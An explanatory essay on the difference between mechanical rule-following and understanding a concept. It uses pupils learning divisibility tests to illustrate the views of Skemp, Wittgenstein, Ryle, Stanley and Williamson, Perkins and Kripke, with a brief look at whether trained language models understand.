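# Understanding versus mechanical rule-following: whether applying a learnt behaviour shows a grasp of the concept behind it

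## Copying, applying, describing and teaching a behaviour

Mechanical rule-following means producing correct behaviour by a fixed procedure without knowing what the procedure is for or why it works. People usually contrast it with grasping a concept, which roughly means understanding what a behaviour or a word is about. Hearing a child recite that seven eights are fifty-six does not show whether the child knows what multiplication is. Philosophers have argued about what would show this at least since Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Teachers face the same problem whenever they set an examination, and so do researchers who test computer programs. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint on current AI systems, treats this as a question that people have already had to ask about animals and infants.

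### Four pupils and the number 3

A whole number is divisible by 3 if it equals 3 times some whole number. Schools teach a shortcut for checking this. If the sum of a number's digits is divisible by 3, so is the number. Suppose four pupils have all met this test in some form.

Maya has memorised which numbers up to 99 pass. She says yes to 57 and no to 58, but she has no answer for 4,728. She is mirroring, which means she reproduces a behaviour in the cases where someone showed it to her, or in close copies of them.

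Amir tests whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding its digits. For 4,728 he gets 21, so the number passes, and he could do the same with a forty-digit number that nobody has written down before. His application of the rule is mechanical, because he does not know what adding digits has to do with dividing. He would carry out the same steps if his teacher had told him that the sum shows whether a number is "lucky".

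Dina can state the procedure: "Add the digits and see whether 3 goes into the total." Describing a learnt behaviour here means saying what it is or what rule it fits. Dina could have learnt to say this by noticing what she herself does, by watching Amir, or from a textbook, and her wording would be the same in each case.

Tess can explain why the test works. She starts from the fact that 4,728 is four thousands, seven hundreds, two tens and eight ones. Each thousand is 999 and one over, each hundred is 99 and one over, each ten is 9 and one over. Collecting the leftovers gives

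4,728 = 4×999 + 7×99 + 2×9 + (4 + 7 + 2 + 8).

Everything before the bracket is a multiple of 3 whatever the digits happen to be, so the whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the bracket is, and the bracket is 21. Since 999, 99 and 9 are also multiples of 9, Tess gets a test for 9 at no extra cost (21 is not a multiple of 9, so 4,728 fails). For 11 she has to change the method. Ten is one less than 11, a hundred is one more than 99, a thousand is one less than 1,001, and 11, 99 and 1,001 are all multiples of 11. The leftovers therefore alternate in sign:

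4,728 = 4×1,001 + 7×99 + 2×11 + (−4 + 7 − 2 + 8).

The bracket is now 9, so 4,728 is not divisible by 11.

Tess can also find out where another pupil has gone wrong. *Foundations of Divisibility*, by Burroughs, Arnold and colleagues, gives university students, many of them future teachers, practice in this. The students prove the test for 3 with the number 248, first by sorting blocks into threes and then by writing 248 as 2×99 + 4×9 + (2 + 4 + 8). They also work on the mistakes of invented schoolchildren. One of these children, Isla, believes that a number is divisible by 7 whenever its last two digits form a multiple of 7. This fails for 114, which ends in 14 but is not divisible by 7, and the converse fails for 105, which is divisible by 7 but ends in 05. The lesson suggests that Isla has copied the format of the test for 4, which uses only the last two digits. That test works because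 100 is a multiple of 4, but 100 is not a multiple of 7. Another child, Olivia, thinks that any number divisible by both 6 and 10 must be divisible by 60. The lesson proposes asking her for the least common multiple of 6 and 10, which is 30 and therefore a counterexample.

That question to Olivia is a small example of teaching, which means bringing another learner to the behaviour through instruction that responds to that learner's mistakes. Transmission requires much less. It means only causing someone else to acquire a behaviour, which Maya could do by leaving her list on a desk.

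### The procedure and the concept it serves

Amir's procedure gives the correct answer for infinitely many numbers, and he carries it out properly, but he may still lack the concept of divisibility. If 4,728 is written as 2×2×2×3×197, anyone who knows what "divisible by 3" means can see that 3 is a factor, but Amir multiplies everything out and adds the digits. If three children want to share 4,728 sweets equally, he may not realise that he can use the same procedure to find out whether any will be left over. In base eight, where the numeral 21 stands for seventeen, he adds the digits, gets 3 and wrongly concludes that the number is divisible by 3.

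A pupil can master a procedure without grasping the concept it serves. Burroughs and colleagues build their lesson on the distinction between what it means for one number to be divisible by another and how to tell from the digits. They say that pupils in middle and high school often memorise divisibility tests without understanding why they work. AMTE's *Encouraging Teachers to Make Use of Multiplicative Structure* (2019), a podcast episode for people who train mathematics teachers, cites research that found a related difficulty among trainee primary teachers, who struggled to use the factors of a number to judge what divides it.

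Knowing the concept is also different from knowing why the procedure works, although Tess knows both. Many people know what it means for a number to be divisible by three and use the digit test to check, but could not prove that the test works. Amir is an extreme case because he knows neither what the test is for nor why it works.

The best-known account of this gap in schools is *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976), by the mathematics educator Richard Skemp. He defined relational understanding as knowing both what to do and why, and described instrumental understanding as "rules without reasons". He imagines a pupil who has missed a lesson and learns from the teacher that the area of a rectangle is length times breadth. The pupil then gets on with the exercise. If someone told him that he did not really understand, he would point to his page of right answers,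 and Skemp concedes that he does understand in his own sense of the word.

The trouble with a rule learnt without understanding tends to come later, when the learner applies it to a new kind of problem. Skemp once helped a boy who multiplied decimals by ignoring the decimal points, then putting one back to keep the same total number of decimal places. The boy used the same method for division and worked out that 4.8 ÷ 0.6 is 0.08, when the answer is 8. Skemp did not think him stupid, since he was extrapolating sensibly from what he knew, and nothing he knew showed that division is different.

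Skemp also acknowledged that rules without reasons are quicker to learn and often quicker to use, and he observed that mathematicians with relational understanding frequently work by rule themselves. Tess, given two hundred numbers to sort, will simply add the digits, and her page will look just like Amir's. A teacher can hardly tell from the marks on the paper which kind of thinking produced them. Skemp thought talking with each pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out, but a teacher with a class of thirty does not have the time. He counted this difficulty in assessing understanding among the reasons why schools go on teaching rules alone.

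### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

Saying that a performance "shows" understanding can mean two things. It can mean that understanding consists in performing this way, with nothing further to find. Or it can mean that the performance is evidence of understanding, as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. In the second sense, a person could perform this way without understanding, or understand without ever performing this way.

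*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by a group from psychology, philosophy and computer science, illustrates the difference with two imaginary computer programs that predict how far an object will have fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP computes nothing and just looks up the distance in a finite table of observed falls. EQUATION computes the distance from d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air friction, which affects real measurements.

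Two scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks success on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks the scores are indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's list of observations leaves implicit at best. A third test score would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about the scores and need an account of what understanding is.

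Someone who thinks of understanding purely as an ability can still prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, because it performs better on new cases. Chen and colleagues point out that if both programs are asked about a time that is not in the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds. Even on this view, though, a test result is only evidence of the ability, because the ability covers indefinitely many cases and a test covers a few. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that a system can pass a test without the knowledge that the test was meant to detect. For example, an image classifier with good scores may change its answer after someone adds a little noise to the picture. They recommend replacing the single examination with a series of probes in ordinary language, with special attention to failures.

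The pupils fit this scheme only in part. Maya works like a look-up table with 99 entries, and on a test of numbers below 100 she may well beat Amir, who sometimes makes mistakes in addition. Amir resembles EQUATION because he can compute answers for numbers he has never met. But unlike the formula for falling bodies, his procedure does not show the relation that makes it work, since the instruction to add the digits does not mention division. The contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION therefore separates Maya from Amir much more clearly than it separates Amir from Tess, and most of the hard cases lie between Amir and Tess.

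### Conforming to a rule and following it

A learner conforms to a rule by doing what it requires, however they come to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 as an example. Continuing with 12, 14, 16 conforms to the rule "add 2", but continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. Conforming to a rule is easy because every action conforms to infinitely many rules, as Yamada observes in *Rule Following* (2010). When Amir writes "yes" beside 4,728, he conforms to the digit test, but also to "write yes if the number is even" and "write yes if it ends in 28".

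Following a rule is doing what the rule requires because of the rule. Nearly all the philosophical difficulty lies in explaining that "because". In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagines Danish boys who learn English at two schools from two different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the speech of all of them, but each grammar guides only the boys who learnt it. Quine holds that a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. By this strict standard, no grammar guides most native speakers of English, whose speech fits the rules of grammar much as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies.

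Different rules can also give the same answers in arithmetic. Suppose one pupil tests whether numbers are divisible by 3 by dividing on paper, and another does it by adding the digits. They agree on every number, so their answers don't show who is using which method. Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers are guided by rules they cannot put into words. Quine did not call this impossible, but he asked what in a speaker's dispositions (standing tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances) would distinguish one unspoken rule from another that yields the same sentences. The two pupils are easier to tell apart than other cases, because if they are asked how many threes there are in 4,728, the one who divided will already have 1,576 on the page.

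### Language models

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text by adjusting its many numerical values. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. An experimenter might fine-tune a model on thousands of numbers, each labelled "yes" if it is divisible by 3 and "no" if it isn't, without ever mentioning digits or division. Nobody writes a rule into the model. The experimenter can then test separately whether the model labels new numbers correctly, whether it can say what the labels mean, and whether it can help a learner who gets them wrong.

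It matters which system one is asking about. Chen and colleagues distinguish a general class of systems from one trained model, and a trained model by itself from the same model with outside resources. A model that sends 4,728 to a calculator has done something different from a model that answers unaided. Chen and colleagues also warn against reading a machine's test results as if a person had produced them. Examiners who infer understanding from a good exam paper rely on assumptions about how people write them, and those assumptions may not hold for a language model.

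### Four positions

Philosophers have given four main answers to what grasping a concept requires.

- Understanding is an ability shown in performance, so that a learner who can go on correctly over a wide enough range of cases, like the pupil whom Wittgenstein imagines continuing a series of numbers, thereby understands.
- Following a rule depends on a practice of correction, in which people treat some responses as right and others as mistakes, and no fact about a learner taken in isolation is enough.
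- Understanding requires giving reasons, so that a learner must be able to say what justifies a response and what follows from it.
- Understanding depends on how the behaviour is produced, a view behind well-known thought experiments by John Searle and Ned Block and behind the proposal of Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, that a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model of it.

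## The view that understanding is an ability shown in performance

Suppose a pupil answers every new question correctly, notices her own slips, and copes when the question changes form. On the view that understanding is an ability, she understands, and there is nothing further to find out. Examiners find this view convenient because they see only performances. The argument for it is that a learner can answer correctly without any of the things usually proposed as the real understanding behind a performance, such as a formula in the mind or a feeling of insight, and can also have them and still make mistakes.

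### The pupil who learns to write numbers

Ludwig Wittgenstein develops this argument in sections 143 to 184 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He starts with a pupil who is learning to write down the natural numbers. The teacher writes 0 to 9 and the pupil copies them, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand. So far the pupil is only copying, and the teacher can get him further only if he goes on to write the figures by himself. He may write them in random order, in which case communication stops. Or he may make a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and we are tempted to say that he has understood, but wrongly. Wittgenstein thinks there is no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake.

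Suppose the pupil gets past this. The teacher shows him how 0 to 9 comes round again in the units and then in the tens, and at some point he continues the series correctly on his own. How far does he have to go before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system? Wittgenstein answers that nobody can state a limit. (Later he imagines a pupil who adds 2 faultlessly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012.)

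Wittgenstein concludes that "the application is still a criterion of understanding." He is answering an imagined opponent who objects that writing out numbers is only applying one's understanding, and that the understanding itself must be a state that is the source of the correct numbers. Wittgenstein suggests that the opponent has in mind something like deriving the series from an algebraic formula. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, and the same is true of any second formula we add to say how to apply the first. To find out whether the pupil has taken the formula as we meant it, we would have to look at what he writes.

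For Wittgenstein, a criterion of understanding is part of what we mean by "understand", not just a sign that people have found to accompany it. Someone who saw no connection between understanding a series and being able to continue it would not have learnt the word. He also observes that "know" and "understand" work much like "can". It makes sense to say that someone has been in continuous pain since yesterday, but it is odd to say that they have continuously understood a word since yesterday. Similarly, people still know how to play chess when they are not making a move. Abilities also last through sleep and long periods without use. Wittgenstein never defines understanding as an ability, though later writers do, and he calls application *a* criterion rather than the only one.

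### "Now I can go on"

Understanding often seems to arrive all at once, and what happens at that moment seems hard to explain if understanding is a standing ability. In Wittgenstein's example, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches, trying to find the law of the series, and suddenly says "Now I can go on!"

Several things could have happened when the watcher realised how to continue the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. He may have been trying out formulas, thought of n² + n − 1 when he saw the 19, and found that it also gave 29. He may have had no formula in mind and noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. He may have simply recognised the series, or thought "that's easy!" with a quick intake of breath. Or he may have only thought "Now I know how to go on", felt some relief, and continued the series.

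Thinking of the formula cannot be the understanding, because someone could think of it without understanding. A pupil might remember n² + n − 1 from the blackboard without knowing that n stands for a number's place in the series. Nor is the formula necessary, since the watcher who looked at the differences understood the series without thinking of it. Feelings cannot be the understanding either. Wittgenstein describes someone who is certain of having remembered a tune, starts to sing it and gets stuck. He also questions why a process should be the understanding just because it occurs in every case of sudden understanding.

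The surrounding circumstances make it right to say "Now I can go on" when the formula comes to mind, for instance that the speaker has learnt algebra and has used formulas like this before. Wittgenstein suggests treating the words as a signal, which we judge by what the speaker does next, rather than as a report on an inner event. If the speaker starts to write and cannot continue, we may say, depending on the case, that he was wrong or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now cannot.

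All this counts strongly against the view that understanding is a conscious experience. It counts less clearly against the view that understanding is a lasting brain state the learner is unaware of, a possibility Wittgenstein considers when he discusses how people learn to read.

### The pupil who learns to read

Wittgenstein uses "reading" here to mean only turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands it. He imagines a teacher who trains people to do this and uses them as reading-machines. A new pupil looks at a written word and makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says "He is reading", but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil goes on to get more words right, and eventually the teacher says "Now he can read!"

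The teacher might now ask whether the pupil was reading that first word after all and, if not, which word was the first he really read. Wittgenstein holds that the second question makes no sense here, unless someone lays down a definition, such as "the first of the first fifty words he gets right". The change was in the pupil's behaviour over many words, so no single word marks it. The question would have an answer if "reading" meant having a certain experience, because there could be a first word at which the pupil had it. It would also have an answer for a mechanical reader built like a pianola, which would begin to read when somebody connected certain wires.

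An obvious reply to that comparison is that training makes connections in the pupil's brain, and that if we knew more about them we could look inside and see when the reading connection formed. Wittgenstein asks how we know that there must be such a connection, and suspects that we find this form of explanation convincing before we have any evidence for it. His suspicion is harder to share now that neuroscientists can study learning in the brain directly. But to identify which changes correspond to reading, a neuroscientist would have to begin by comparing pupils whom a teacher had already sorted into readers and non-readers by listening to them.

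Listening to someone read also settles cases in which his own sensations mislead him. Wittgenstein imagines a fluent reader who is given an unfamiliar text and a drug that makes him feel he is reciting it from memory. We would hardly conclude that he was not reading. Another man pretends to read Russian by memorising one sentence and saying it while looking at the Cyrillic letters. He knows he is pretending, and anyone could soon find out by showing him a second sentence.

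### Ryle's regress

Wittgenstein's arguments make it hard to say what inner understanding could be. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued that inwardly consulting rules could not explain what makes an action intelligent. He gave the paper as a lecture in 1945, as president of the Aristotelian Society, and expanded it in the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Dougherty's *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* traces the continuing debate about practical knowledge to this lecture.

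Ryle argued against the belief that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. According to this belief, a good chess move is intelligent because the player first called to mind some principle of good play. But a player can consider principles stupidly, for instance by recalling one that has nothing to do with the position on the board. The considering must therefore be intelligent too. By the same belief, it would need an earlier act of considering a principle about which principles to consider, and that act would need another before it, so nobody could ever begin. Since people do play good chess, some intelligent acts must happen without the person first consulting a principle.

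Ryle took a second version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if those premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premises will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the conclusion, and accepting another premise does not give him that ability.

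People do consult rules, for example when they cook from a recipe. But using a rule well takes skill, so consulting rules cannot be what makes action intelligent in general. This is also a reason not to give too much weight to a learner's ability to state a rule. The lecture contrasts knowledge held like an exhibit in a museum with knowledge held like a tool in a workshop. Someone who recites the rules of chess correctly but cannot play might have knowledge only in the first way.

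### Drill and training

Not every regular performance shows intelligence, so in *The Concept of Mind* Ryle distinguished habits, which teachers build by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they build by training. In drill, the learner repeats an action so that each performance copies the last. A recruit learns to slope arms by going through the same motions until he can do them without paying attention, and children learn the alphabet in the same way. Learning to shoot well or read a map takes training, which includes plenty of drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the recruit's own judgement. A person with a trained capacity is still learning while he exercises it. Ryle describes a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests his footing, is ready for surprises, avoids repeating a mistake and keeps using a new trick if it works.

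Maya, who memorised which numbers up to 99 are divisible by 3, has a habit in this sense. Ryle contrasted giving the answers to multiplication sums by rote with working them out. So mirroring, however accurate, shows no understanding.

Amir, who adds the digits without knowing what the test is for, is harder to classify. He works out his answers, can handle numbers he has never seen, and can add again if he suspects a slip, so his use of the digit test shows a capacity. Yet he goes on adding the digits in base eight, where the test fails, so with divisibility he behaves like the drilled recruit. Mechanical application can therefore count as understanding the procedure but not what it is for.

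*Ryle and Wittgenstein on Intentionality*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects that Ryle's division is not real. No two situations are exactly alike, so anyone who applies a rule has to apply it to something new. Even the trained seal that Ryle thought merely repeated its tricks may be adjusting to new circumstances. The post concludes that learners differ only in the degree or depth of their learning. This seems right, but Ryle can accept it without giving up much. Teachers can say that the mountaineer adjusts to far more than the recruit does, even if they don't know exactly where habit ends.

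### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They began from grammar. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "she knows where to find a bicycle", and the second plainly describes knowledge of a fact, that a bicycle can be found in a certain place. Likewise, they said, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

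They think the regress does not refute this, because it works only if a person must contemplate a fact before using knowledge of it. People often use such knowledge without doing so. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a man leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using his knowledge that this is how the door opens without having to say so to himself.

They also distinguished knowing how to do something from being able to do it. A master pianist who loses both arms in an accident still knows how to play the piano, although she no longer can. A ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she can't do herself.

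An obvious objection is that a non-cyclist could watch someone ride past, hear a friend say "that is a way for you to ride a bicycle", believe it correctly, and still not know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson replied that the cyclist must think of the way of riding in a practical manner. They allowed that this involves having certain complex dispositions, which brings performance back into the account. If they are right, knowing how to ride does not consist in riding well, but an instructor would still find out who knows how by watching people ride.

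Philosophers have not settled the matter. Paul Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address that reuses Ryle's title, also questioned whether knowing how and knowing that are two kinds of knowledge. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* argues that the recent debate misappropriates Ryle and ignores most of the arguments in his book. The outcome has limited bearing on the four pupils. Amir knows how to carry out the digit test, and if Stanley and Williamson are right, he also knows that adding the digits is a way for him to do so. He could know both without knowing that the test has to do with division.

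### Understanding as flexible performance

In education the best worked-out version of the view comes from the psychologist David Perkins, in *What Is Understanding?*. He describes knowledge as information on tap and skill as routine performance on tap. A student shows the first by reproducing a fact when asked, and the second by doing a familiar kind of sum. Understanding a topic is being able to perform *flexibly* with it, by explaining, justifying, extrapolating, relating and applying in ways that go beyond routine. A teacher in his project, who was about to introduce the classification of plants and animals, asked her students to go home and invent a classification system for the contents of a junk drawer. Another of his examples is a physics question with no numbers in it. If something falls from an aeroplane, and we ignore air friction, will it land ahead of the plane, behind it or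 directly below? Students who can calculate may still not know. (It lands directly below, provided the plane keeps its speed and course.)

Perkins disagrees with the many psychologists who prefer to say that understanding is a mental model and flexible performance merely a symptom of having one. He argues that having a model isn't enough, because a person must also be able to reason with it. A student who pictures electric current as water in a pipe must still work out what happens to the water where the pipe narrows, and can get this wrong. Similarly, people who know their own neighbourhood well still give visitors bad directions. A defender might reply that having a model includes being able to use it, but Perkins says that this concedes his point. He adds that people can also perform flexibly without such a model, as they do when they speak their first language without any picture of its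 grammar.

A psychologist could fall back on structures that guide behaviour without ever coming to mind. Perkins thinks this adds little, because such a structure is just "whatever it takes to regulate the performance". He also warns against assuming that orderly behaviour needs an inner plan, since termites build nests without any of them having a plan of the nest. But he dismisses these structures too quickly, because two pupils who perform alike may have different things regulating their performance, and it could be worth knowing what regulates each pupil's.

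The philosophers of mathematics Delarivière and Van Kerkhove defend a similar view in *The Mark of Understanding* (2021). They argue that saying someone understands something always means saying that the person has certain abilities, which depend on the thing understood and the context. They came to the question partly through computer proofs. After mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, some complained that such a proof brings no understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think this complaint stays vague until someone says what the understanding would consist of. Jeremy Avigad, who also works on the philosophy of mathematics, likewise thinks that an explanation of mathematical understanding should cover the abilities used in mathematical reasoning.

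Delarivière and Van Kerkhove give two arguments against treating a mental state as the mark of understanding. The weaker is that nobody can observe other people's mental states, so we could never tell whether Euclid understood geometry. But we can detect real things indirectly, as doctors did when they diagnosed infections from fevers long before they could see bacteria. Their better argument is that we can identify the right mental state for understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational only by asking which states let people do the right things. If we met a superb mathematician whose mental states were quite unlike everyone else's, we would add hers to the states that count rather than decide that she understood nothing.

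### Hard cases

Memorisation looks like the easiest case, since one three-digit number is enough to expose Maya, but it reveals an awkward feature of Perkins's version, in which a performance shows understanding only if it goes beyond what the learner has practised. Perkins says that students who had already sorted five junk drawers would not show much by sorting another. Two pupils could therefore hand in identical work that shows understanding in one and routine in the other, and an examiner would need to know what each had done before to mark it properly. Opponents of the view imagine a more extreme case, a list long enough to answer every question anyone will ever ask.

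Lucky success is less of a problem for this view. Ryle discussed a marksman who hits the bull's-eye once. To decide whether this was luck or skill, spectators consider his other shots, his past record, the excuses he makes and the advice he gives his neighbour. A skilled marksman can hit the target again when the wind rises or the target moves. A pupil who tosses a coin for each answer has only one chance in 1,024 of getting ten yes-or-no questions right. However, a bad but consistent strategy can do better than chance. A pupil who always says "no" when asked whether a number is divisible by 3 will be right about 67% of the time on whole numbers picked at random, because two in every three are not divisible by 3. More questions of the same kind will not help the pupil or the examiner much, so the examiner does better to ask about numbers that *are* divisible by 3.

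Stanley and Williamson's pianist belongs to a different group, the people who seem to understand but cannot perform. A defender of the ability view can fairly answer that she has lost only one of the abilities that go with knowing the piano. She can still hear a wrong note, choose a fingering for a pupil and say why a passage is difficult. Someone completely paralysed can show no abilities outwardly, but can still do sums in his head. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove allow for this when they say that people can keep their abilities to themselves, although abilities are not private by nature. A defender can reasonably say that the paralysed man understands arithmetic because he would answer correctly if he had a way to communicate, but this explanation relies on what is going on in him now, while he is giving no answers.

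The ability view is at its strongest in the case of Amir, the blind rule-follower. Everything that shows he does not understand divisibility is something he cannot do, such as spotting a 3 among a number's factors. A critic who says he lacks some further inner grasp should be able to name a difference it would make, and the defender can then add that to the list of abilities.

The critic can reply by supposing that Amir is trained on the list. His teacher drills him to look for a 3 among the factors, to add the digits whenever three people are sharing, and to add and subtract alternate digits in base eight, which is the correct test there. He also learns Tess's proof by heart. The critic then asks whether Amir now understands or just has more procedures. A defender of the ability view will say that this depends on how he handles a problem his teacher did not foresee. If he is lost, he still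 does not understand, but if he copes with it and with whatever else people think of asking him, the defender sees no reason to go on calling him mechanical.

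## The view that following a rule depends on a practice of correction

We can say that a learner understands because she can go on correctly only if we know which continuation is correct. Nobody worries about this with the digit test, because everyone agrees that 4,728 is divisible by 3. In sections 185 to 242 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what makes one continuation right and another wrong. He considers the teacher's examples, the formula and whatever passes through the learner's mind, and finds that none of them settles this alone. Many readers have concluded that people can follow rules only within a practice, in which they train one another and treat some responses as right and others as mistakes.

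### The pupil who writes 1004

The pupil in section 185 can already write the natural numbers. His teacher has taught him to write other series when she says "+2", "+3" and so on, and has given him exercises with numbers up to 1000. She then asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to add two, and points to how he began the series. He replies that he went on in the same way.

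Repeating the old examples will not help the teacher, because the pupil accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes "+2" as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". He is like a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

The teacher may protest that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein does not dispute this, but he denies that in meaning it she had a thought that already contained the step. She probably never thought about 1002, and certainly did not think separately about every later number. He compares her protest with "If he had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in after him", which can be true of someone who had not been thinking about drowning.

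As with the algebraic formula, the pupil might take any further explanation, such as "write every second number", in his own way. Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox in section 201, that a rule could not determine any course of action because every action could be interpreted as according with it. He answers that every action could equally be interpreted as conflicting with the rule, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. He blames the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it, or replacing one statement of it with another. He says there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that people show it in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

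Wittgenstein gives the example of a signpost. A walker has learnt to go the way it points, and does not usually interpret it. She can follow it because people have a custom of putting up signposts and going by them. For the same reason, he denies that just one person could have followed a rule on just one occasion.

According to section 202, thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it. The pupil who writes 1004 sincerely thinks he is adding two. If his own impression were the only standard, he could never make a mistake. His teacher's correction gives him a standard that does not depend on his impression.

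### Following a rule blindly

People who follow rules well also run out of explanations. If someone asks Tess why she writes 1002 after 1000, she can say that she is adding two, but she will soon be able to add only that this is what adding two is. Wittgenstein writes in section 219, "I obey the rule *blindly*." He means that Tess doesn't choose among possible next steps and has no further reason that leads her from the rule to writing 1002, not that she is like Amir, who has no idea what his procedure is for.

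An argument from the philosopher Paul Boghossian helps to explain why. Reiland presents it in *Rule-Following II*, a survey of the recent debate, using the rule "answer every email as soon as you receive it". To apply the rule, I must notice that I have just received an email and infer that I must answer it now. But if inferring is itself following a rule, I need another inference to apply the rule of inference, and so on without end. The regress resembles the one that Ryle took from Lewis Carroll. Alexander Miller replies that someone with the right training goes from the email rule to answering the email without using a second rule. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because we seem to treat the rule and the arrival of the email as *supporting* the conclusion, whereas training might only cause us to reach it. He prefers to deny that every inference involves following a rule.

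If reasons end somewhere, the practice works only because people usually do the same thing. Mathematicians rarely quarrel over whether somebody has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein counts this among the things on which our language rests. When an imagined critic asks whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true, he answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not an agreement in opinions. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains this agreement as agreement in how people act, judge, correct and continue their practices.

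### Kripke's sceptic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into an argument that has dominated the discussion ever since. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he asks you to suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. (If you have, choose a larger number, since there is always one that you haven't reached.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

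x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but disputes that you used "plus" to mean the sum. If you meant quus, and want to go on using the word as you did before, you should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he challenges the reader to say which. The sceptic lets you know everything about your past behaviour and everything that has gone on in your mind, so that the challenge isn't about poor memory or limited evidence. If you still can't find the fact that made "plus" mean addition, he concludes that no such fact existed. He asks about the past only because he needs words with a settled meaning to put his question, and his conclusion, if correct, also applies to what you mean today.

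Kripke sets two conditions that a fact must meet to count as an answer. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the extensionality condition, is that the fact must pick out the correct response in every case, so for 68 + 57 it must select 125 and exclude 5. Almost everyone accepts this condition. The second, the normativity condition, is that the fact must show why you *should* answer 125, and not just predict that you will. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Some think that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation. Others think that it must guide the speaker and justify the answer, so that 125 is not just a guess.

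Your past answers do not help, because every sum of numbers below 57 fits quus as well as plus.

In Kripke's view, an instruction in your mind does not establish that you meant addition either. Suppose you learnt to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic replies that by "count" you meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any words you use to explain "count" in the same way. A special feeling of meaning addition would not settle the matter either, because you could not work out from a feeling what to write for 68 + 57.

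Kripke rejects the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic claims that there is no fact for these hypotheses to be about. The Encyclopedia adds that people do not usually work out what they mean by "plus" by looking for the simplest theory of their own past behaviour.

Kripke spends longest on the proposal that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum when asked, even for sums nobody had yet put to you. He objects that your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had read them, and a new version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake, but if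 her dispositions fix her meaning, she means addition without carrying and 28 is correct. Finally, a description of what you will say doesn't answer the sceptic's question about what you ought to say.

### Why a machine would not settle it

Someone might try to answer the sceptic by building an adding machine and saying that by "plus" they meant whatever function it computes. Lapses of concentration and changes of mind don't affect a machine, and its gears or circuits seem to fix every answer in advance.

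Kripke replies by asking what "this machine" refers to. It could be the program or design the engineer has written down. But a program is a set of instructions in symbols, and the sceptic can reinterpret those symbols just as he reinterpreted "count". If the engineer says the program is an abstract mathematical object, not the symbols on the page, she still has to say what makes this object, rather than a quus-like one, the program she had in mind.

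Suppose that "this machine" means the physical object on the desk. Because it has a finite number of parts, it can accept and produce only numbers up to some length. For example, an eight-digit calculator might show "E" whenever a sum exceeds 99,999,999. It could be an adding machine that has no room for larger sums, or a machine for a function that agrees with addition up to that point and has no value, or the value 5, beyond it. Infinitely many functions fit everything the calculator can do.

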